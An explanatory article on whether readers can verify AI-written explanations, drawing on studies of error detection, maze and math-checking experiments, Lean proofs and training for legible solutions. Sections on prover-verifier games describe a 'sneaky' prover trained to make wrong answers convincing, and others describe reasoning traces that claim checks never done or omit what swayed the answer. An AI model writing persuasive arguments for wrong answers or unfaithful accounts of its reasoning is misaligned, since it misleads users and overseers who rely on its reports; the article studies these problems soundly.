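# Checking AI-Written Explanations: What Readers Can Verify and Whether Questioning Helps

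## Explanations, verification and how error detection is measured

An AI-written explanation is text that an AI system gives to support an answer. Most such text now comes from large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that learn from very large collections of writing and reply to what users type. LLMs usually give reasons without being asked, such as supporting details for a fact or the steps of a calculation. The reader then has to decide whether the answer is right, often with little besides the explanation to go on. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study how well people do this and whether letting them ask questions helps.

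*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2024 study that observed 16 people using ChatGPT to answer factual questions and math problems. One problem asked how many grains of rice Sue would put on the last square of a Go board if she put one grain on the first square and doubled the amount on each square after it. The answer for a board with *n* squares is 2^(*n* − 1), but ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. Each square too many or too few makes the answer wrong by another factor of two.

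Looking up a Go board would expose the mistake, and asking ChatGPT where it got the number of squares might too. Rechecking the doubling would not. The participant who had this question initially judged the answer correct, then checked sources, saw the error and submitted the right number.

Most readers can look up a Go board, but few could have caught the mistake in the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, all written by an unreleased model. A day later the company withdrew three of them because a wrong sign had broken a central argument and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

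### Three things called an explanation

The rice calculation gives reasons for an answer about the world, and those reasons can be right or wrong regardless of what happened inside the model. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in this sense, to mean a description of why the answer is correct. They don't assume that it also describes why the model produced the answer.

People also use "explanation" for an account of how the model reached its answer. One kind is a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model generates before it answers, though some products show only a summary of it. Another is a post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the answer is fixed. A model can easily write one, even for a wrong answer. To prepare materials for a second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose both right and wrong answers and asked ChatGPT why each was correct, and it wrote a paragraph for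 every one.

An explanation of how a model reached its answer should be judged by its faithfulness, meaning whether it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. A list of the model's steps may be unfaithful. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study accounts stating that a system split up a task, consulted sources and verified its own recommendation. They call such an account "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence."

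In the third, older use, a separate predictive model, which need not write any text, issues a forecast or a label (for example, that a defendant will be rearrested or that a hotel review is fake), and another method reports which inputs weighed most. Two well-known methods of this kind, LIME and SHAP, approximate the model from outside, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) points out, so they raise the same doubt about faithfulness. Much of the experimental literature on "AI explanations" is about highlighted words and weighted inputs, and its results may not carry over to paragraphs of argument.

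A faithful explanation accurately reports how the model reached its answer, but the model may have used a false premise. A model can also reach an answer by a route nobody can see and then write a valid proof that doesn't describe that route. Fok calls faithfulness largely irrelevant to someone deciding whether to accept a single recommendation, since that person needs help establishing whether the recommendation is correct. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer who wants to know whether the model will go wrong on other cases. Here, "explanation" means any text an AI system gives to support an answer, whether or not the text describes how the system got there.

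### Understanding, agreeing and verifying

A reader understands the rice calculation when they can follow every line, see why the powers of two appear, and repeat the argument to a friend. A reader who submits ChatGPT's number as their own agrees with it, perhaps because the argument convinced them or because they were in a hurry. Fok defines verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct. The participant with the Go board understood and agreed before verifying anything. How much work verification takes depends on the claim and on the reader's resources. A claim is checkable for a given reader when establishing its truth takes less work than finding the answer from scratch.

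A proof can also be verified without being understood. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. It also relays the story of a mathematician who could not make sense of the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A Lean version of that manuscript could establish whether the formal statement holds without helping him understand why.

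Even then, someone has to confirm that the formal and written versions make the same argument. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution. If so, a computer has verified a proof that mathematicians are still struggling to follow, but the verification doesn't cover the paper they are reading, although they thought it did.

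### Four kinds of interaction

With a static explanation the person only reads. "Interactive" can mean several quite different things.

Some displays let the reader step through an explanation, open and close parts of it, or trace a number back to where it first appears. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built three such displays for school-level word problems, including a diagram with quantities as nodes and operations as links. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), software marks faulty steps in a reasoning trace in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect, so the reader has to judge the marks as well as the reasoning.

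Or the person may question the system, as Kim's 16 participants did. A clarifying question asks what someone means or wants ("does 'last square' mean the corner?"). A probing question tests whether a claim is true ("how many squares does a Go board have, and where can I see that?"). Only the probing question addresses the error in the rice sum, but a count of messages would treat both the same.

The system can also question the reader. Before showing its total, it might ask how large the board is, which would prompt at least some readers to look. Finally, in what researchers call debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, the person who must decide which answer is right. If one adviser's total assumes a larger board than the other's, the judge has a good idea where to look. A finding about one of these arrangements is weak evidence about the others, since someone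 dragging a slider through a proof, for example, isn't asking any questions.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two readers accept or reject each one. Reader A accepts all 100 and so judges 80 correctly. Reader B rejects 12 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones, and so judges 12 wrong answers and 68 right ones correctly, which is also 80. Their accuracy is the same, even though B caught 12 of the 20 errors and A caught none.

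A and B differ in both their detection rate and their false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reader rejects or flags, which is 0% for A and 60% for B. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reader rejects or flags, which is 0% for A and 15% (12 out of 80) for B. Overreliance is the acceptance of wrong outputs. When the reader can only accept or reject, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the detection rate, which gives 100% for A and 40% for B.

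Neither rate means much alone. Someone who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. What one wants to know is discrimination, how well a reader tells right from wrong outputs, apart from any general readiness to accept or reject. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory and goes by the name d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.15) is −1.04, so d′ is about 1.3.

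The formula assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Wrong answers tend to give a stronger impression than right ones, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The reader rejects any answer whose impression is above a certain threshold, which signal detection theory calls the criterion. A more suspicious reader sets a lower criterion and rejects more right and wrong answers alike. Both rates go up, but d′ stays the same, provided the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, as the formula assumes.

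Two more invented readers illustrate this. Reader C sees exactly what Reader B sees but is warier, and Reader D rejects 60% of answers at random.

| Reader | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% | not measurable |
| B | 12 | 12 | 80 | 60% | 15% | 1.3 |
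| C | 16 | 26 | 70 | 80% | 32.5% | 1.3 |
| D | 12 | 48 | 44 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

D detects errors at the same rate as B but cannot tell sound answers from flawed ones. C catches four more errors than B but gets ten fewer verdicts right. If missing an error is much worse than rechecking a sound answer, C is still the better checker.

The formula doesn't give a usable d′ for Reader A, because z of 0% is minus infinity. The common correction is to add half a rejection to each count and one to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It would give A a d′ of about 0.5, but only because the totals, 20 and 80, are different. It is more accurate to say that A never tried to tell the answers apart.

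A detection rate can be misleading without the false alarm rate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's own correct judgment, the person kept that judgment 80% of the time. When the advice was right and the person was wrong, people adopted it only 34% of the time, which is a false alarm rate of 66%. Together, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, so the high detection rate mostly reflects people's tendency to keep their own judgment whether or not the AI was right.

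Chen and colleagues found a change in false alarms that a detection rate would have hidden, though their overseers were five LLMs and not people. Each had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, with the evidence against every wrong one in plain view. Longer and more rigorous-looking traces left detection between 99% and 100%. In the most susceptible model, however, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues read this as a shift in the criterion. With detection already at its ceiling d′ is hard to estimate, so the false alarm rates are the safer thing to quote. The two frontier models in the test barely moved. (Anyone comparing these studies should know that Chen and colleagues count a rejected error as a "hit", while Berger and colleagues count an accepted piece of good advice as one. The value of d′ comes out the same either way, but the sign of the criterion flips.)

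The mix of correct and incorrect explanations in a test also affects what its scores mean. Zhou and colleagues gave each of 125 students ten explanations, nine with a planted error and one correct. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% correctly, and those with the diagram judged 85.6% correctly. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%. Because each student saw only one correct explanation, each student's false alarm rate could only be 0% or 100%. Students also had to name the faulty step, which is better evidence because they couldn't do it by rejecting everything; 66.1% managed it with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. However, the displays added colour coding and a summary of the problem along with the controls, so the controls may account for little of the gain. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, for locating the error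 and for response time, which is unlikely to be right for all three.

### Why ratings cannot stand in for these measures

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they feel they understand it. These ratings are easy to collect and reflect the reader's experience, but Reader A could give the highest rating on every question.

The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that people's ratings of an explanation can be a poor measure of whether they detect errors. In the experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, people rated the quality of its justification at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Their confidence in their own final answer was, if anything,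 higher when Theta was wrong (5.47 against 5.26). Yet they ended up with the correct answer 78.2% of the time when Theta was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. In either case, 28% would have asked a follow-up question. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the 17.2% doesn't indicate how often people would answer correctly in everyday use when an AI is wrong.

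The explanations people rate most highly are sometimes the ones that help them most. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI predictions that were sometimes wrong. Explanations written by an LLM got the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and they also helped people most. People who saw them followed 89.2% of the correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the prediction. The ratings alone would not have shown this benefit. In Kim's experiment, adding an explanation also raised ratings, from below 3 to about 5.5, but people accepted more of the wrong answers.

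## What makes a written explanation checkable

Written explanations helped people answer LSAT questions, but in Kim's experiment they led people to accept more wrong answers. To explain why results on AI explanations vary so much, Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation.

### Solving a maze and checking a route

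Fok's argument is about a person who gets a recommendation from an AI system, perhaps with an explanation, and then makes the final decision. Fok wants to know when the two together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. A person who always accepts the recommendation does exactly as well as the AI, and a person who always ignores it does as well as they would have without it. To do better than both, the person must keep the AI's right answers and replace some of its wrong ones, which means telling them apart case by case. They could do that by solving every problem themselves, but then the AI would save them no work. So a useful explanation has to let them establish whether the answer is right with less work than solving the problem takes. Fok's last premise, an empirical one, is that most explanations researchers have tested don't do this and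 most tasks don't allow it.

Fok's example is a maze. The AI says whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person has to search the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the route, the person can run a finger along it and look for walls. Fok compares this to a class of problems in computer science called NP-complete, such as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries match. Nobody knows a method that answers such questions quickly in every case, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each border once. (Computers solve mazes easily, so the comparison only holds for the person's effort.)

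A legal route through the maze proves that the answer "yes" is right, but a route that goes through a wall shows only that the explanation is bad, because the maze may have another route that the AI didn't draw. Fok calls this one-sided verifiability. When the explanation fails, the person has to search the maze themselves, and if they reject the answer without searching, they may be rejecting a correct one. If the AI answers "no", it has no route to draw, but it could trace an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit, which is about as easy to follow as a route. Whether a person can check an answer therefore depends partly on whether the explanation contains the right kind of evidence.

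Fok also imagines a maze with three exits and asks which is closest to the start. Drawing a route to one exit hardly helps, since the others may be closer. Fok expects that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. But the person would still have to trust that each route is the shortest, unless the maze has no loops and so only one route to each exit. They can check that a route is legal by looking at what the AI drew, but to check that it is the shortest, they would have to rule out all the routes the AI didn't draw.

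Fok supports the argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and there was no complementary performance. In five, people could verify the answer and there was complementary performance. In the other three, people working with the AI did as well as or better than either people or the AI alone, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

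That is a strong pattern, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations enable verification, and they did so after the results were published. Their table lists written explanations of logical-reasoning questions as not enabling it. Yet in the more recent LSAT study, explanations of such questions helped people recover from wrong predictions. Readers with the passage in front of them may be able to verify more of an explanation than the table indicates.

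### Conditions for a checkable claim

The drawn route is easy to check for reasons that also apply to prose. Each move either crosses a wall or doesn't, whereas a sentence such as "the figures broadly support this" rules out so little that hardly any evidence could count against it. The moves also come one at a time. When a single sentence contains a count, a conversion and a multiplication, the reader has to separate them before checking any. Even a reader who knows that the total is wrong won't know which step caused the error.

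Someone looking at the maze also has the premises, because they can see the entrance, the exit and the walls, and know the rule against crossing the walls. Written explanations often leave premises out. ChatGPT's total for the grains of rice depended on the size of the board, and a reader who saw only a power of two would have to work backwards to find the board size used.

Readers can check a stated premise only if they have access to evidence for it, such as a Go board, a floor plan or a passage in a document. If the evidence is in a database that only the AI company can search, outsiders can't check the premise.

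Checking all the steps, and that they add up to the answer, also has to take less work than starting afresh. The explanation needn't cover the whole solution. Fok expects a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze to help, because finding the last tenth is much easier than solving the whole maze. By contrast, a printout of every weight in a large statistical model may be definite, complete and faithful, but nobody could use it to verify a decision.

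Psychologists had identified similar conditions by studying groups of people. Fok draws on work by Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who in 1980 described when one member of a group can demonstrate a solution to the others. The members need a shared language or mathematical system and enough information to reach a solution within it. Those who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has the answer needs the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. A group can succeed at a mathematical puzzle if just one member has the right answer, but a question of taste or judgment may have no answer that anyone can demonstrate.

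Readers, too, need to know enough to check an explanation. A child who hasn't learned division can't check a unit conversion, however clear the explanation is.

### One calculation written in two ways

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their displays with the problem of finding the area of a bathroom floor that is ten six-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet.

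Suppose an AI system wrongly converts 120 inches to 12 feet and gets 60 square feet. It might write:

> Taking the size of the tiles into account and converting to feet, the bathroom has a floor area of about 60 square feet.

Or it might write:

> 1. The width is 10 tiles × 6 inches = 60 inches.
> 2. 60 inches ÷ 12 = 5 feet.
> 3. The length is 20 tiles × 6 inches = 120 inches.
> 4. 120 inches ÷ 12 = 12 feet.
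> 5. The area is 5 feet × 12 feet = 60 square feet.

Both versions contain the same mistake. In the numbered version, a reader can find it by doing the division in step 4, and can see that step 5 would be right if step 4 were. The single-sentence version shows no steps, so the reader can check it only by working out the area, which means solving the problem themselves. The word "about" makes it even harder to check, since someone could defend 60 as "about" 50.

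Checking the numbered version takes almost as much work as solving the problem, though, because both involve five lines of arithmetic. The main advantage of the numbered version here is that it shows where the mistake is. Checking would save more work if the AI had needed to search for its method, as in a hard proof or a large maze.

Now suppose the AI gets the conversion right, but the floor plan also shows an alcove with eight more tiles. These add 2 square feet, so the right answer is 52. The explanation says 50, and all five of its calculations are correct. Nothing in the text mentions the alcove, so a reader could check every calculation and still accept the wrong answer unless they went back to the floor plan.

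A missing step is somewhat easier to notice than a missing fact, because the line after the gap doesn't follow from the line before it. But the reader has to know the subject well enough to see the break. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace may be coherent from line to line and still skip critical reasoning that only a strong model could supply.

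One remedy for omissions is to have the explanation claim that it is complete. Here, "The plan shows no other tiled area" would be false, and anyone with the plan could catch the error. This works when the reader can compare the claim with a short list or a drawing. It works less well for "no other study contradicts this", since checking that could mean searching the whole literature. An adviser who deliberately withholds evidence can exploit this difficulty, which matters in the experiments on debate.

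### When readers bother to check

A checkable explanation does no good if the reader accepts the answer without checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat whether to check as a choice people make by weighing, consciously or not, the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Suppose a hard maze takes someone 10 minutes of effort to solve, finding the right exit is worth 20 minutes of effort to them, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If they accept its answer without checking, they gain 0.8 × 20 = 16 minutes on average. If they solve the maze alone, they gain 20 − 10 = 10. If the AI highlights its route on the maze, checking it takes 1 minute. One time in five the route crosses a wall and they have to solve the maze themselves, so checking gains them 20 − 1 − 0.2 × 10 = 17 minutes on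 average, which makes it the best of the three options.

But if the AI describes the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), following it might take 4 minutes. Checking then gains only 14, so they should accept the answer without checking it. The table gives the gains for this case, for an easy maze, and for a hard maze with more at stake. In the easy maze, solving takes 1 minute, checking a highlighted route takes half a minute, and checking a written one takes 1 minute. All these numbers are invented except the 80%, which is the AI's accuracy in the experiments.

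| Strategy | Easy maze, answer worth 20 | Hard maze, answer worth 20 | Hard maze, answer worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Solve the maze alone | 19 | 10 | 30 |
| Check a highlighted route | 19.3 | 17 | 37 |
| Check a written route | 18.8 | 14 | 34 |

If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *B* the value of a right answer, *s* the cost of solving and *v* the cost of checking, then checking beats blind acceptance when

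(1 − *p*)(*B* − *s*) > *v*

This assumes that checking reveals every error. The left side gets smaller as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI in the hard maze were right 95% of the time, it would make sense to spend at most half a minute checking, and even the highlighted route would take longer than that to check. So a more accurate system needs explanations that are quicker to check, or people will reasonably stop checking them.

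If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is a good strategy, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok would not call deferring on that occasion inappropriate, but an overreliance rate counts it as a failure.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. Highlighting the AI's route didn't detectably change how often people accepted a wrong exit in the easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), but it reduced this overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50). Both results fit the table, because people can easily solve a small maze themselves and so have less need of the route. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes (25 by 25), but didn't find one.

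Written routes led to more overreliance than highlighted ones in both the medium and the hard mazes, and in an exploratory analysis they were no better than no explanation. In the hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the last study, people gave up more of their pay to get explanations when the maze was harder, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

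Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a display meant to make the mistakes impossible to miss. When a route crossed a wall, the display showed the rest of the route in blue. Overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version, and the blue marking comes close to telling them which answers are wrong.

The other results are more informative, but they come from a favourable case. The researchers built the AI to show a route through a wall for every wrong exit and a legal route for every right one. Participants therefore never saw a bad explanation of a right answer, which is the case that makes verification one-sided. They also practised with feedback before the test, so they could learn what a crossed wall meant. An LLM can write a wrong explanation with no visible error, and the experiments didn't test whether people would make the effort to check one. In the hard mazes, people with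 highlighted routes also chose the right exit more often overall, so the drop in overreliance wasn't just a general increase in suspicion.

### Making the steps easier to inspect

Zhou and colleagues told the students in their experiment to look for errors, so the results measure how well people check once they have decided to. The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose average time per question was very short or very long. The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and the students had no time limit.

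Each student saw nine planted errors, each of a different type: a calculation error, a counting error, a unit conversion error, a wrong operator, a wrong formula, a wrong value taken from the problem, a contradictory step, a missing step and an invented fact. The tile calculation above, with its 12-foot length, would count as a unit conversion error. The explanations had four to seven steps.

One group read plain text, a second saw the text one step at a time, a third saw it in a format similar to computer code, and a fourth saw a diagram.

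| Format | Correct verdicts | Possible detection rate | Faulty step located | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 71–82% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 78–90% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 81–92% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 84–95% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The paper doesn't report the third column, which is calculated from its average scores and its mix of nine wrong explanations and one right one. Students with plain text got 7.35 of ten verdicts right on average. They therefore caught between 6.35 of the nine errors (71%), if they all accepted the correct explanation, and 7.35 (82%), if they all rejected it. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the diagram. These ranges don't overlap, so students with the diagram caught more errors on average, however they judged the correct explanation. The ranges for the other two displays overlap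 with the range for plain text, so their extra correct verdicts could in principle have come partly from students accepting the correct explanation more often, although students with these displays also located the faulty step more often.

All three displays significantly beat plain text, both for the verdicts and for locating the faulty step, after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence on verdicts is strongest for the diagram (p = 0.003) and weak for the text in steps (p = 0.047). The three displays didn't differ significantly from each other, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues also tested each type of error separately and found no significant difference for any of them. They take this to mean that the benefit is general, but with so few students per format, the test may have been too weak to detect differences.

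Besides the colour coding and the summary, all three displays put the problem and the explanation side by side, which could also make it easier to notice a number the explanation had copied wrongly. Students didn't value every feature equally. Zhou and colleagues found that 97% of those with the diagram were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time, compared with 57% of those with the code. Students couldn't ask the system anything, so one who didn't understand why step 4 divided by 12 could replay the step but couldn't get a reason for it.

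### Training models to write checkable solutions

Besides changing how explanations are displayed, researchers have tried to train models to write text that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model on grade-school math, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model got better at the problems, but it started to solve each one in several different ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

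To prevent this, the team used a training game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", which estimates whether a solution is correct. The aim is a pair with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the prover's solution to every problem is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

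Soundness asks for more than a high detection rate on a typical set of errors, because it covers solutions written to fool the verifier.

Each round of the game first trains the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then trains in two roles, set by its prompt. Its reward is highest for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the "helpful" role and with an incorrect one in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on these attempts, so the prover has to find subtler tricks.

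Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, and by the end they did as well as they had with the model's original solutions. The model solved many more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot that the team describes as potentially flawed. If it holds up, the game produces a skilled deceiver along with the clear explainer, and anyone who uses the method has to keep the two apart. The method worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but not with one that had a ten-thousandth or one that matched the prover.

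In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the legibility tax at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems solved against 80%. They tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get answers right. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, and has to keep the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method. They acknowledge that this version may have done so badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

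Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging, but a wrong solution could also be short and structured. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to produce an argument for the wrong answer, so catching the error depends on the verifier.

The word "legible" can be misleading because researchers use it in different senses. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* notes that Kirchner and colleagues use it to mean that a weak verifier can reject bad answers, whereas Emmons and colleagues (2025) use it to mean that a person can read and follow the text. A model could score well on the second measure by writing clear explanations of false answers.

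### Sources and machine-checked proofs

A link to a source can help readers check a factual claim, much as the highlighted route helps them check the solution to a maze. Fok gives the example of an AI that answers "Ulm, Germany" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence that says so in an encyclopedia article. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Highlighting works less well when the AI has to judge whether a film review is positive. In Fok's invented review, the AI highlights praise for the special effects and says "positive", but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted praise is in the review, but the reader has to read the rest to find out that it doesn't settle the question.

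A link therefore makes a claim checkable only if it leads to a passage that bears the claim out, in a source that the reader has reason to trust. A link to a 200-page report may bear out the claim somewhere, but finding the place could take longer than looking up the answer independently. And a passage can support a claim that other sources contradict, which is the alcove problem again. (Sources also affect how readily people accept an answer, whether or not they open them.)

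With a machine-checked proof, the reader can leave checking the individual steps to a computer. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. If an author leaves a placeholder where a step should be, Lean flags it. These checks catch vague wording, unstated premises and skipped steps with almost no effort from the reader.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, but reading it requires knowing both Lean and the mathematics. If someone mistakenly enters the length of the bathroom as 12 feet, Lean will still confirm that 5 × 12 = 60, because it can't check the measurement.

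More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts have no Lean version, so mathematicians have to check them by reading the arguments. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts, but Lean would reject a formal proof with a step that depended on it.

The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the paper, so a reader who wants to rely on the computer's check would have to start from the Lean statement and work back to the paper.

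### Accounts of the model's own reasoning

An explanation may also include claims about what the model did, such as "I converted each side to feet and then double-checked the result". The reader can check the conversion by redoing it, but they can't verify that the model double-checked the result because they can't see the process that produced the answer. Even if the area is right, the model may have reached it some other way.

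Kim and Lee's 2026 translator is a clear example. It writes out a solution step by step, but the answer comes from the solver, which may have reached it by a much more convoluted route. In tests, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this "faithfulness", but it only measures whether the two answers match, not whether the steps do. Readers may well be able to check the text as an argument about the problem, but it would be wrong as an account of how the system found the answer.

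The same model is more worrying in its sneaky role, where its prompt contains the correct answer and training rewards it for making a different answer look convincing. A reader who took the steps as a description of how the model chose its answer would miss the most important fact, that the model was trained to argue for a wrong one. Kim and Lee set this up on purpose, so it shows that a model can write such text, but not how often ordinary reasoning traces are like this.

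Testing whether a trace is faithful takes more than one run of the model. A researcher might give it the tile problem again with an added remark that a professor thinks the answer is 60. If the model now answers 60 instead of 50 whenever the remark is included, the remark has influenced it. If the trace contains only a calculation, with no reference to the professor, it omits a cause of the answer. Someone reading only that trace could correct what looks like an ordinary arithmetic mistake but couldn't discover why the model made it.

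Kirchner and colleagues treat explaining a model's reasoning and making its solutions legible as separate goals, either of which is possible without the other. Readers need to know how the model reached its answer when the answer depends on work they can't repeat, such as a search through hundreds of documents. A log then helps more than the model's own account, if the search software keeps the log and the model can't edit it. The log can show which documents the model opened, but not whether they affected its answer.

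## Why explanations win acceptance for wrong answers

Readers rarely have such a log, and an explanation can make an answer more convincing without making its errors any easier to find.

Suppose Reader B, who rejected 12 of 20 wrong answers and 12 of 80 right ones, did so without seeing any explanations. Now each answer comes with a fluent paragraph supporting it, which makes all the answers, right or wrong, seem less wrong by half a standard deviation. B will reject only about 8 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. B's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is unchanged (d′ is still 1.3), but B accepts four more wrong answers. B's correct verdicts still rise from 80 to 83, so the explanations would appear to help in a study that measured only accuracy.

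How much a reader should learn from an explanation depends on how likely the AI would have been to write it if the answer were wrong:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(explanation | right answer) / P(explanation | wrong answer)

Here the odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If the AI can write an equally convincing explanation either way, reading the explanation should not change the reader's odds. The experiment with the fictional system Theta seems to have come close to this case, since people rated its justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically.

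An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out, like the bathroom calculation that ignored the alcove. One question in that experiment was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A paragraph arguing for "yes" could truthfully say that Brazil is the continent's largest country by area and population, but omit the continent's total population. That figure would settle the question, but anyone arguing for "yes" has a reason to leave it out.

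### Length, fluency and the feeling of understanding

Psychologists have found that people prefer longer, more detailed explanations and often find explanations compelling even when their content is thin or irrelevant. Kim and colleagues, who review this work, note that surface features have more influence on readers who lack time or knowledge. Those are often the readers who ask an AI system for help.

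A text can also look careful when it isn't. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reproduces a reasoning trace in which DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long trace before answering, works out an integral. Near the end, the model writes that direct computation could verify the result, but instead of doing the computation, it only remarks that the function is continuous and restates the answer. The answer happens to be right, but the model could write the same sentences after a wrong one.

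Readers may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much stronger for mechanisms than for facts or procedures. Someone reading a fluent explanation doesn't have to put it into their own words, so they may feel they have followed an argument that they couldn't reproduce. The study didn't test AI-written explanations, so applying its result to them is an extrapolation.

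More direct evidence comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested people on flawed chains of reasoning. They were poor at detecting omissions, perhaps because people are used to filling in unstated premises in everyday arguments. Those who agreed with the model more and trusted it more detected fewer errors. Agreement may make people less careful, or people who miss an error may have no reason to disagree.

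### Training on human approval

LLMs learn some of their persuasiveness from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If raters approve of convincing wrong answers, the training rewards those too.

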